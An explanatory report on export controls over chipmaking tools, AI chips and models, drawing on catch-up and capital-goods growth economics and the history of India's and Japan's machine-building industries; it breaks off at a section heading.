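# Denying Machine Tools, Chips or Models: What Slows a Rival's Technological Catch-up

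## Tools, products and the chain that leads to AI

Technology denial is a country's refusal to sell a rival the goods or know-how that would help the rival catch up. Governments mostly do this through export controls, which require firms to get a license to ship a listed item abroad or to ship anything to a listed buyer. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated such rules against communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Since 2018, the United States has aimed export controls at China's chip industry, and in 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chip-printing machine to China.

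A government trying to slow a rival's technological catch-up can withhold finished products or the machines the rival would use to make its own. Withholding a machine deprives the rival of everything the machine would have made over its working life, rather than a single product, unless the rival learns to build the machine itself. In that case, the seller loses a customer and may gain a competitor.

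### Machines that make things

Economists call such machines capital goods. INSEE's *Industry producing capital goods*, a definition from the French statistics office, covers durable goods used mainly to produce other goods, which would include a lathe or a delivery van. Whether a good counts as capital depends on the buyer's purpose. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which keeps the US national accounts, treats a household's car as consumption (BEA's *consumer durable goods*) but a firm's new vehicles as investment. It also treats software a firm buys as investment (BEA's *equipment and software*), so a capital good need not be a physical object.

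A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal into parts. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter, a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the workpiece, and a press bends sheet metal. *Machine Tools*, from the European toolmakers' association CECIMO, explains that the trade calls them "mother machines" because they make the parts of every other machine, including other machine tools. A country that has good machine tools can therefore use them to make more, while a country without them has to start with foreign ones or with worse ones of its own.

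Chipmaking tools work on silicon to tolerances of nanometers. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a chip factory, or fab, moves a thin disk of silicon through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, which add and remove material to build up a pattern of wires and circuits. Lithography machines print the pattern with light, etching machines cut it into the surface, deposition machines lay down films (the best of them one atomic layer at a time), and inspection machines look for errors. An ordinary tool costs $5 million to $10 million. A machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, costs nearly $400 million. Tools account for 70–80% of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of building a fab.

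The complexity of the EUV machine suggests why it is hard to copy. It has more than 100,000 parts and fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning each into a plasma that emits the light, which mirrors then steer onto the silicon. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), congressional testimony by a former White House official who wants stricter controls, gives these details. The next most advanced type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), prints coarser patterns, so a fab has to repeat steps to make fine ones.

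### From a lens to a chatbot

The chain that leads to AI begins with the parts of chipmaking tools, such as lasers, lenses, vacuum pumps and power supplies. Toolmakers in one country depend on part-makers in another. According to McGuire, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron both need components that only American firms make. McGuire also estimates that five companies hold 80–85% of the world tool market: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research.

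A fab needs other imports besides its tools. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists special materials, design software and licensed chip designs. It calls such inputs chokepoints when a country cannot make advanced chips without them and can get them only from the United States and its allies.

The product is the AI chip, a package that combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. A country short of either part is short of AI chips. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, which supply computing power, known in AI as compute. An AI lab uses compute to train a model, which produces a very large file of numbers, and then to run the model for customers. The chain ends with services such as answering questions, writing computer programs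 and translating.

Along this chain the words "tool" and "product" change places.

| Good | Whose product it is | Who produces something else with it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser or lens | Component maker | Toolmaker, which builds it into a machine |
| Lithography machine | Toolmaker | Fab |
| AI chip | Fab | AI lab or cloud company |
| Trained model | AI lab | Any firm that writes software or serves customers with it |

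The distinction between tools and products is most confusing for AI chips. A chip is output for the fab that makes it, but equipment for the lab that expects to use it for years. A graphics card in a gaming computer is a consumer durable. A policy of "deny tools, not products" therefore has to specify the buyer. Refusing to sell AI chips to a lab denies it capital goods, so economists' findings about countries that cannot get capital goods may partly apply. But unlike lathes, which help make more lathes, AI chips are used to make models, so a rival with a warehouse full of them is no nearer to having a fab.

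### Three things to refuse

Policy toward China has concentrated on three links of the chain. On the first day of a refusal, the rival's losses look like this:

- Tool denial takes away the machines the rival's fabs would have installed next, while the installed ones keep running and the AI labs lose no compute at all.
- Chip denial takes away the next additions to the rival's compute, while the chips already in its data centers go on working.
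- Model denial takes away the use of the model itself, along with the answers the rival's labs might have trained their own models on.

Denying tools thus takes the longest to affect the rival's AI labs, but the delay is shorter if the seller also stops repairing the tools it has sold. American rules bar US persons from servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs. The Netherlands and Japan largely had no such bar when McGuire testified in November 2025, and he thought Chinese fabs probably could not keep their DUV machines running without ASML's engineers. Controls may also cover only part of a link in the chain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists parts of the supply chain that controls had left open to China, including some advanced chips under license, some tools, and computing power rented from third parties. A lab that can rent the chips it may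 not buy loses little for some time.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a problem specific to model denial. In July 2026, Anthropic was calling for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese labs were closing the gap by distilling American models without permission (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

The denials also depend on one another. CSET argues that if China cannot import tools, it must import advanced chips, which the United States, South Korea and Taiwan can then refuse to particular buyers. McGuire describes the reverse dependence, in which a ban on chip exports works only as long as China cannot make the chips itself. Neither argument requires refusing chips to everyone, and Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, proposed withholding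 the tools while still selling chips for peaceful commercial use. The preference for protecting the means of production predates the chip dispute. In 1976, a Pentagon panel under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments urged the United States to protect manufacturing know-how ahead of most finished goods.

Denial can also extend to the components of a tool. In February 2026 two committee chairmen in the US House asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously," Reuters (2026) reported. Once China learns to make an item, there is no longer a reason to refuse it, so such a list gets shorter over time, starting with the least advanced items.

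### What catching up means

The economic historian Moses Abramovitz gave the classic account of catch-up in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). He supposed that each machine in a leading country embodied the best technology of the year in which a firm installed it. When the leader replaces a ten-year-old machine, it gains ten years of progress. A follower's ten-year-old machine was already out of date when new, so replacing it with the newest model gains more than ten years of progress. The further behind a country is, the more it can gain this way, and the gains shrink as it catches up.

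Abramovitz tested this on sixteen countries and found a rank correlation of −0.97 between their productivity in 1870 and their growth over the next 109 years, meaning that countries that started lower almost always grew faster. But all sixteen had industrialized, and the relation reversed between 1938 and 1950. Abramovitz thought that besides starting behind, a follower needed what he called social capability, roughly the education, firms and institutions to use the new machines well, and he admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. The argument also assumes that the follower can get the leader's technology. He counted trade among the channels through which technology spreads, and denying a rival tools closes part of that channel.

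The gap between leader and follower can be measured by how much better the leader is today, how fast that difference is changing, or how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader improves by *g* points a year and the follower is *D* points behind, the follower is *D/g* years behind. If the follower improves by *h* points a year, the gap grows by *g − h* points a year, or shrinks if *h* is larger than *g*.

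A given gap in AI performance amounts to fewer months when the leading models are improving faster. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis in May 2026, it reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and the best of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by 8 points, or four months, since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months. The best models were presumably improving faster than their trend in early 2026, and the conversion is rough anyway because new models arrive in jumps.

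The choice of test matters at least as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times better. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, but the lag was about two months on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report.

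In July 2026, about three months after that evaluation, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, however, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, placed the model's preliminary Epoch score exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the release did not visibly change the rate of Chinese progress.

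The pace of catch-up changes, though. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on narrow hacking tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, as quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November, the headline of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast a lag of up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold.

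### A test for a lasting denial

None of these gaps measures the effect of a denial, because a rival may be far behind for reasons unrelated to what others refuse to sell it. A denial is a durable constraint if it still holds the rival below its likely path after the rival has had years to adjust. Identifying one requires comparing the rival's output some years later with the output it would have had if it could have bought what it was refused.

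In a hypothetical case, a rival's fabs make 100,000 AI chips in the year a tool denial begins and 300,000 five years later. If they would have made 900,000 with imported tools, the denial is cutting their output by two thirds and is still an effective constraint. If a shortage of engineers would have held them to 320,000 even with those tools, the denial now has little effect. Supporters of the denial note that the leader makes millions of chips, and opponents note that the rival has tripled its output, but neither fact shows how much the denial is slowing the rival.

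The same caution applies to real figures. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1–2% of what American companies produce. The refusal to supply EUV machines very likely contributes to this gap in level, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much. Chip output also differs from compute, because a country can buy, rent or smuggle chips it does not make, so any comparison should specify which link in the chain is being measured.

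Nobody can observe what would have happened under free trade, so every use of the test rests on a guess about it. That guess must include whatever the rival was going to do for itself. Gregory Allen points out in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that China's 2015 industrial roadmap already called for homemade immersion DUV machines before 2025 and homemade EUV machines before 2030. Progress toward those goals therefore cannot, by itself, be attributed to the controls. Allen also warns that selling freely did not keep China dependent in solar power. The United States placed no controls on machines for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines.

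### Two expectations

Some expect that denying a rival machines also cuts off everything downstream. McGuire makes the strongest version of this argument. If the controls on chipmaking tools work, he argues, the United States also keeps its hold over advanced chips, data centers and AI models, but if they fail, China can make all the chips it needs. He expects them to work because he considers these tools the hardest thing in the world to copy.

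Others expect that denying a rival tools will instead push it to learn to make its own. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* claims that American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools, and that lost sales reduce US toolmakers' research budgets. A later CSIS paper, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, argues much the same, though it grants that the controls have disrupted China's access to leading-edge chips and equipment.

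Refusing to sell a machine can both slow a rival and lead it to make its own, because the two effects come at different times. The rival's output can be lower for ten years, and it can still have a toolmaking industry in the eleventh. People disagree about how long the learning takes and whether the seller's own technology will have moved on by then. On both points, the difficulty of the machine probably matters more than the rival's determination. In his CSIS paper, Allen accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese firms want homemade tools more, but denies that this is evidence they will get them sooner.

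Fear of a cutoff can lead companies to start replacing foreign technology before anyone refuses to sell it to them. In 2019 the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, though no significant US control applied to the company. A government that threatens to stop sales but lets them continue can therefore prompt a rival to learn without having withheld anything. Allen concludes that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy and few of the benefits. That favors the strict policy only if it would hold.

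## Why the capacity to make machines limits growth

Refusing to sell a country machines can reduce its output by a fixed amount, or it can slow the growth of its output. Slower growth is worse in the long run because the shortfall widens every year. Which effect a refusal has depends largely on what the machines are for. Economists worked this out between the 1920s and the 1960s, mostly while advising or studying poor countries that wanted to industrialize quickly.

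### Machines that reproduce themselves

Lowe (1955), in *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, divided an industrial economy into three groups of producers. The first, the machine-tool group, makes equipment for making equipment. The second uses that equipment to make machines for consumer industries, such as looms. The third uses those machines to make consumer goods, such as cloth.

A country's stock of machine tools limits how fast it can add equipment of any kind, because machine tools are needed to make other machines, including more machine tools. Looms, for example, cannot make new looms, but machine tools can. Lowe called the machine-tool group the bottleneck in any rapid expansion, and compared its ability to reproduce itself to the way people, animals and plants maintain and increase their numbers. He argued that making any machine takes an earlier machine, so production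 cannot be traced back to labor and nature alone, as some economists, chiefly the Austrian Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, had claimed.

The bottleneck can be a tiny part of the economy. Suppose that equipment in every group is worth two years' output and that a tenth of it wears out each year, so replacing it takes a fifth of the country's output. By Lowe's formulas, consumer goods then make up 80% of output, machines for making them 16%, and machines for making machines only 4%. If that 4% disappeared, shoppers would notice nothing at first, but the lathes used to make looms would wear out, and later the looms would too.

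Lowe also traced what happens when extra workers arrive in an economy with no spare equipment. To equip them, people have to save by buying less cloth. That idles some looms, which can't be used to make steel. But fewer working looms need fewer replacements, which frees some of the loom makers' lathes and some of the machine tools that would have replaced those lathes. The machine-tool makers first use this freed capacity to make more machine tools for themselves. Only then can they equip more loom makers, who equip more weavers, and consumers have less cloth in the meantime.

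Poor countries start with almost no machine-tool group or loom makers. Lowe examined an optimistic calculation that such a country could raise income per head by 2% a year while saving only 6% of income, if it kept to cheap manufacturing projects. He replied that the calculation holds once the country has the machines but leaves out the years of going without while it builds them. Importing equipment greatly shortens the wait. Most countries begin by importing looms, which help consumers soonest, but the Soviet Union concentrated on machine-making equipment from the start.

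Lowe's categories overlap, as he admitted, and chipmaking tools don't fit them neatly. Some of the chips that a lithography machine prints may end up in the controls of another, but lithography machines can't make the lenses they need. In Lowe's scheme, a lithography machine is therefore closer to a loom, which makes cloth, than to a lathe, which can make parts for other lathes. To limit a rival's ability to build its own lithography machines, the seller would also have to withhold the lenses, the lasers and the equipment that makes them.

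### How fast machine output can grow

The Soviet economist Grigorii Feldman expressed this reasoning as a formula in 1928. Prasanta Mahalanobis, a statistician who helped design India's economic plans, arrived at it independently in the 1950s. *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis* (Bhagwati and Chakravarty, 1969) gives the derivation.

Let *I* be the value of the machines a country makes in a year. The country keeps a share λ of them for making more machines and sends the rest to consumer industries. Once installed, a machine cannot move from one use to the other. Each unit of machines kept for machine-making adds β units to yearly machine output. Next year's output is therefore this year's plus λβ*I*, which is the same as multiplying by 1 + λβ, and after *t* years

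*I*(*t*) = *I*(0) × (1 + λβ)^*t*.

In the long run, output of consumer goods grows at the same rate as output of machines, λβ a year, because consumer industries depend on the machines sent to them. A country can raise that rate by keeping back more machines to build other machines, or by getting more output from each one. Feldman's article, translated in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, covers both.

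Suppose λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5. Out of every 100 units of machines, the country keeps 40 for machine-making, and these add 20 units to the next year's output. Machine output therefore grows 20% a year and is 6.2 times as large after ten years. The country could lose a fifth of its machine output at the start and then carry on as before, or it could lose nothing at the start but have to use worse machines from then on, which add only half as much output and so lower β to 0.25.

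| Years | No loss | One-off loss of a fifth | β halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 96 | 110 |
| 2 | 144 | 115 | 121 |
| 3 | 173 | 138 | 133 |
| 10 | 619 | 495 | 259 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 3,067 | 673 |

The one-off loss reduces output more for the first two years, but halving β reduces it more from the third year on. After ten years, output is 2.6 times its starting level in the country with the halved β, compared with 5.0 times in the country that lost a fifth.

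Economists call the one-off loss a level effect. The country's output stays at 80% of what it would have been, which leaves it permanently about 15 months behind. Halving β is a growth effect, because the delay keeps lengthening. The country needs 19 years to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in ten.

Once growth recovers, the denial's effect on growth becomes a lasting effect on the level of output. If the country gets β back up to 0.5 after five years, growth returns to 20%, but output stays 35% below its old path, or nearly two and a half years behind. A seller could still point to that shortfall at year ten, though the denial stopped doing new damage at year five. Feldman and Mahalanobis treated β as a constant, so they did not address how quickly a country can restore it by learning.

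The growth rate λβ also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the machines used in machine-making wears out each year, growth is λβ − 0.1, so the country in the example grows by 10% a year instead of 20%. With β halved it doesn't grow at all, because the new machines it keeps for machine-making only replace those that wear out. If a seller also stops servicing machines it has already sold, they wear out faster, which slows growth further.

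A government can respond by raising λ, the share of new machines it keeps in the machine industry. With β halved, raising λ from 40% to 80% would restore growth to 20%, but consumer industries would then receive 20% of new machines instead of 60%. A government willing to make its people wait for consumer goods can thus shift much of the burden of a tool denial from its machine industry to its consumers.

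Even when nobody is refusing to supply anything, such waiting means fewer consumer goods at first and more later. Suppose that machines sent to consumer industries also add 0.5 units of yearly output each, and compare a country with λ = 0.2 to one with λ = 0.4. The country with λ = 0.2, which keeps fewer machines for machine-making, has more consumer goods for six years and fewer from the seventh year on.

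### Spending scarce foreign currency

A real country can import machines as well as make them, but its foreign earnings limit how many it can import. Sen and Raj (1961), in *Alternative Patterns of Growth under Conditions of Stagnant Export Earnings*, considered a country whose export earnings do not grow. Such a country can spend its foreign currency on consumer goods, on machines that make consumer goods, or on machines that make those machines.

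An example with round numbers invented for this report shows how the three differ. In it, the country can spend $100 million a year abroad, and each $100 million of machines adds $50 million to yearly output. Machines start work the year after they arrive and never wear out, and labor and materials are plentiful.

- Buying consumer goods gives people $100 million worth every year and never more than that.
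- Buying machines that make consumer goods gives them nothing in the first year, $100 million worth in the third and $450 million worth in the tenth.
- Buying machines that make machines gives them nothing for two years and only $25 million worth in the third. It draws level with buying consumer-goods machines in the sixth year, at $250 million, and by the tenth it yields $900 million.

The further up the production chain a country buys, the more slowly its growth starts and the faster it later becomes. If a country that buys machine-making machines is refused them in the first year, it loses little until about the seventh. Its consumers would even be better off for a while if the refusal led the government to buy finished goods instead. A country that also used some of its new machines to make machine tools would eventually grow at a compound rate, as in Feldman's formula.

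Mahalanobis illustrated the same choice with fertilizer at a 1963 conference in the Vatican, whose papers appeared as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. India needed far more fertilizer than it made. It could import fertilizer, import a fertilizer factory that would take five or six years to build, or build a plant that made the machinery for one new fertilizer factory every year. The machinery plant would have a one-time cost of less than $100 million in foreign currency, but it would take five or six years to set up, and the first factory it equipped would take about five more.

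In the *Study week* discussion, the economist Robert Dorfman summed up the conclusion as a preference for the most indirect method of production, even though it would delay the fertilizer by ten or twelve years. One objection was that India would have to import fertilizer, and perhaps grain, while it waited. The plan's cost should have included these imports, and it was not clear that Mahalanobis had counted them. Mahalanobis answered that a hungry country could not wait indefinitely for a true optimum, and conceded that the policy might not suit a small country.

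### What trade changes

Bhagwati and Chakravarty thought the case for India's strategy rested on a mistake, because Mahalanobis's model leaves out foreign trade. If India could sell cloth abroad and buy lathes, the number of lathes it could make did not limit how much it invested. Their survey suggests that Mahalanobis, who had recently visited the socialist countries, simply equated more investment with more home-made machines.

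Defenders of the strategy later said that world demand for Indian exports was stagnant, so India could not have bought the machines abroad. Bhagwati and Chakravarty doubted that the planners had seriously believed this. The plan that began in 1956 covered export earnings only in passing, and the balance of payments had been comfortable in the years before it. Bhagwati and Chakravarty did accept that trade removes the limit completely only for a country that can export as much as it likes without driving down the price.

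An embargo partly restores the assumption they criticized, because a country that nobody will sell a certain machine has to make it or do without, however good its exports are. But the country can still buy unlisted machines, buy listed ones through a third party, or import the finished goods.

A country that can import finished goods may still grow more slowly if it cannot import machines. *Trade, development, and growth* (Srinivasan, 2001) extends the Feldman-Mahalanobis model to a country that has two sorts of consumer good and two sorts of machine and at first does not trade. If it opens trade in consumer goods only, it specializes in the one it makes more cheaply and swaps some of it for the other. Its people are better off, but growth does not change because machine-making goes on as before. If it opens trade in machines only, it gets more machines for the same effort and puts some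 of them back into machine-making, so its growth rate rises.

The same argument in reverse is the theoretical case for denying a rival tools rather than products. Losing trade in machines lowers a country's growth rate, while losing trade in consumer goods has only a level effect. Srinivasan's algebra also gives the size of the growth loss. Suppose the two types of machine matter equally, and making one of them at home takes four times as much capital as getting it through trade. Losing the trade then halves the growth rate, matching the halved β in the worked example. This assumes the country can partly substitute the machine it is good at making for the other. If it needs the two in a fixed one-to-one ratio, the growth rate falls by three fifths.

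The growth effect depends on β staying constant as machines pile up. In most modern growth theory β falls, because each additional machine has fewer workers to run it. Srinivasan points out that opening trade then raises income but speeds up growth only until the country reaches the higher level. In a standard version of that theory, where capital earns a third of national income, doubling the price of capital goods eventually leaves output per worker 29% lower but doesn't change long-run growth.

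The decline is slow, however. With capital wearing out at 5% a year, and the workforce and technology together adding 3% a year to growth, half of the decline takes about thirteen years. A country that loses access to foreign machines may therefore grow more slowly for a decade or two, even if in theory the loss lowers only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. Srinivasan makes a similar point about opening trade, that the short and medium run is what matters to developing countries.

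### India's capital-goods strategy

India applied the argument in its Second Five-Year Plan (1956 to 1961). Metals, machinery and chemicals got 70% of planned industrial spending in that plan and 80% in the next, according to Matthews's *The Techno-Economic Development of the Indian Machine Tool Industry* (1980).

India expanded its machine-building industry but did not achieve fast growth. Machine-building rose from 4.5% of industrial output in 1946 to 23% in 1960 and about 31% in 1974, while in Japan the share was still 18% in 1958. India's national income grew by 3.5% a year under the First Plan, 4.0% under the Second and 2.9% under the Third, when income per head rose by only 0.4% a year. Growth under the plans was faster than in the last half-century of British rule, when it averaged less than 1%, but much slower than Soviet growth under a similar strategy. Unemployment rose from 5.3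 million at the start of the Second Plan to 9.5 million in 1966.

Matthews concludes that a shortage of machine-making capacity was probably not the main limit on India's growth. Most Indians were too poor to consume less so that the country could invest more, and even fast-growing industries left much of their equipment idle. Other economists had suspected something similar when the government drew up the Second Plan. Bhagwati and Chakravarty recount that C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmanand had argued that the capital India most needed was food for the workers who would build things.

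Between 1955 and 1965 India put 12.3% of its net output into new capital, but total output grew by only 3.4% a year, partly because import controls sheltered high-cost producers. Matthews cites domestic costs two or three times world prices for some products. In the formula, India raised λ while β stayed low, and its import controls helped to keep β low, as a foreign embargo might have. Shekhar (2025) compared India with China and attributed India's sluggish manufacturing largely to slow productivity growth and low investment rates.

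India's record is evidence against the idea that a government can get fast growth just by directing machines into machine-making. It is weaker evidence about a country that has the engineers, savings and customers to use more machines but cannot get them. A seller considering a denial would want to know whether its rival is mainly short of machines, because refusing them does little harm to a country whose main shortage is something else.

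### Measuring what equipment does

Equipment might matter more than its price suggests, because a country that buys a machine also benefits from the research that went into it. Developing countries did less than a tenth of the world's research and development in the 1990s, and Srinivasan notes that most of them benefited from the rest by importing equipment.

In *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth* (1991), J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers compared countries' growth in output per worker between 1960 and 1985 with the share of output each invested in machinery. They allowed for other investment, labor force growth and how far each country started behind the United States. Every extra 1% of output invested in machinery went with about a third of a percentage point more growth a year. Investment in buildings and other assets had a much weaker link to growth.

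The correlation between investment in machines and growth might well exist because fast growth causes firms to buy machines. De Long and Summers tested this by looking at prices. If growth were driving up demand for machines, they should have been expensive in fast-growing countries, but they were relatively cheap there. De Long and Summers concluded that investment in equipment returned about 30% a year to society as a whole.

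Alan Auerbach, Kevin Hassett and Stephen Oliner challenged the result in 1994, finding that data for rich countries fitted an ordinary growth model, in which machines earn no exceptional return. Two years later Magnus Blomström, Robert Lipsey and Mario Zejan split the record into five-year periods and found that a country's growth in one period predicted its investment in the next better than investment predicted growth. They studied fixed investment as a whole, so this does not settle the matter for machinery, but it weakens any claim that the correlation is causal. Srinivasan distrusts such comparisons generally, arguing that researchers have so much choice of countries, years and variables that one can usually reverse another's finding by choosing differently.

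Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum's *Trade in Capital Goods* (2001) bears more directly on denial. A handful of countries do most of the world's research and also export most of its equipment. Eaton and Kortum modeled this trade and used data on equipment production and trade between countries to estimate how high the barriers to buying equipment were. From the barriers they calculated what equipment cost in each country relative to other goods. Differences in that relative price accounted for about 25% of the differences in productivity between countries. They attributed about half of this, or roughly an eighth of the differences in productivity, to barriers to trade in equipment.

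An eighth of the gap between rich and poor countries is a large share for a single cause, though most of the gap has other causes. Even that estimate is open to question, because Eaton and Kortum inferred the prices from trade flows. In *Relative Prices and Relative Prosperity* (2007), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used surveyed prices and found that investment goods cost no more in poor countries than in rich ones. They are expensive only relative to consumer goods, which are cheap in poor countries. This suggests that the main problem is that poor countries are inefficient at making machines, or the goods they trade for machines.

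Eaton and Kortum were also measuring ordinary obstacles to trade, which affect every kind of equipment. An embargo leaves most equipment available but makes a few machines nearly impossible to buy. A country's loss could be much smaller than their average, or larger if a factory's other equipment cannot run without the missing machine.

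## How toolmaking is learned: Japan

How long a rival suffers from being denied machines depends on how quickly its own firms learn to build them. Feldman's and Mahalanobis's growth models leave out this learning. Economic historians know more about it, mostly from studying metalworking. Japan is their most striking case, because in about thirty years it went from importing its best machine tools to making more machine tools than any other country.

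### One problem, many customers

Until about 1840, hardly any American firm specialized in one kind of machinery. The machine shops of the Massachusetts cotton mills, for example, also built locomotives. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg 1963) traces how specialized toolmakers then emerged and what the rest of industry gained from them.

Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars have different uses, but their makers face similar problems. All these products need metal parts cut accurately to shape, which means holding the work steady, feeding it to the cutter and controlling heat and friction. Rosenberg called this overlap technological convergence. A toolmaker who solves a problem for a gunmaker can sell the solution to a sewing-machine maker.

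Thomas Blanchard's lathe for shaping gunstocks could also shape the wooden forms on which shoemakers build shoes. Locomotive builders made crankpins on lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle hubs. Bicycles also needed ball bearings, and only grinding machines could make the balls round and uniform enough. After 1900 the car industry became the toolmakers' biggest customer, buying 25–30% of their output.

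Know-how also moved with people. Albert Eames, who had worked in firearms, introduced an improved press for making casting molds while a foundry foreman at a sewing-machine company. In 1878, Albert Pope made the first American "Columbia" bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, describes Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island toolmaker that used its own inventions, sold them as equipment, and trained workers who left to found new firms.

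Each customer thus paid for some of the learning that benefited the next. A toolmaker with few demanding customers will probably learn slowly, even if it has a copy of every foreign machine.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, asked whether computing developed as machine tools had. Bresnahan found that Rosenberg's account works well where the main customer is a technologist, because maker and user can treat the problem as purely technical. It fails in the commercial markets where computing has created most of its value. Inventing something useful for those markets also takes knowledge of the customer's business, so knowledge builds up in different places and firms share it differently.

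Rosenberg's account seems to apply to chipmaking tools, since their users are engineers in fabs. But the makers of these tools have fewer industries to learn from. A lathe maker that loses its aircraft customers can still learn from carmakers, while a lithography firm that cannot sell to advanced fabs has few other customers to learn from.

### What a buyer does not get with the machine

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and that drawings and manuals do not contain. An experienced machinist can hear that a cutter is going dull, and a good fitter can assemble a spindle so that small errors in its parts cancel out, but neither could write down everything they know.

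The economist Kenneth Arrow said in a 2016 discussion of Rosenberg's work that a firm that sells information, unlike one that sells a roll of steel, still has what it sold, and that the buyer may use the information against the seller (Teece 2019, *Roundtable discussion Nathan Rosenberg Memorial Issue*). Information is also impossible to pass on completely. Arrow had in mind inventors trying to convince financiers, but a firm trying to copy a machine has a similar difficulty.

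A firm that buys a lathe can take it apart, measure every piece and draw it. But it can't learn from the parts which earlier designs failed, or how the maker kept the casting from warping. It also doesn't get the complaints from hundreds of other users that the maker uses to improve the next model. A firm that copies the lathe may therefore get its version working just as the maker replaces the original with a better one.

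Some of this knowledge crosses borders when governments allow it. Richter, a historian at Bielefeld University, found that small and medium-sized American and German toolmakers exchanged so much technology that the two countries did not have fundamentally separate ways of making things. Denying a rival only machines leaves such exchanges open, so a denial that also covers licenses, repairs and engineers' visits is more likely to cut off the know-how.

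### Japan before 1945

Japan learned to build textile machinery well before it learned to build good machine tools. By 1938 it made nearly all the textile machinery it needed and exported more than 30 million yen's worth a year, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Japanese Trade Studies, Special Industry Analysis No. 24*. It had displaced Britain as China's main supplier. Its machinery makers had demanding customers close by, since Japan's cotton industry was among the largest in the world.

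Japanese firms also made ordinary lathes and drilling machines, but factories and arsenals imported many of their precise and specialized machines from the United States and Germany. In 1936, Nissan bought designs and factory equipment from the American carmaker Graham-Paige. In Lowe's terms, Japan could make its own looms but still relied on foreign suppliers for many of the machines that make machines.

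Some toolmakers were already passing skills on to their suppliers. *Management Policies and Industrial Sector Ecology in Japan's Postwar Machine-tools Industry* (Tackney, 2012) uses Japanese-language histories to follow one of them, Okuma of Nagoya. In the 1930s, Okuma began giving work to small outside shops, which it graded by ability. It sent workers to inspect the shops and train their staff, and invited the shops' workers into its plant. By the end of the decade it had 60 to 80 of these suppliers.

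In July 1940 the United States began requiring licenses to export machine tools. The order named no country, and American factories were short of machine tools themselves, but Japan soon lost most of its American supply. Japan could still get German machines by the Trans-Siberian Railway until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. After that, Japan had almost no foreign source.

Japan passed a law in 1938 to build up its own toolmakers. It also bought many machine tools abroad in the late 1930s, so it entered the war with a large stock of foreign machines that it could keep using after it was denied new ones. The US Strategic Bombing Survey counted 5,088 aircraft built in Japan in 1941 and 28,180 in 1944. The shortage of foreign machine tools may have limited production, but it did not prevent aircraft output from rising more than fivefold.

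The effect on precision is harder to judge. The aircraft maker Kawasaki built a German engine under license and had constant trouble with it. A more powerful successor was so hard to make that about 270 fighters were left without engines, and in 1945 the army fitted them with a different engine. Better foreign grinding machines might have helped. But Japan was also short of nickel for its steel, the army had drafted skilled workers, and American bombers hit the engine plant in January 1945, so we can't tell from this case how much damage the missing machine tools did.

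Tackney reports that the larger Japanese toolmakers improved technically under the wartime economy, while a national standards program raised quality at the smaller ones. They still had not caught up with foreign makers by the early 1950s, when Japan's imports of machine tools rose steadily and people in the industry worried about how far domestic machines lagged behind.

### Buying in order to learn

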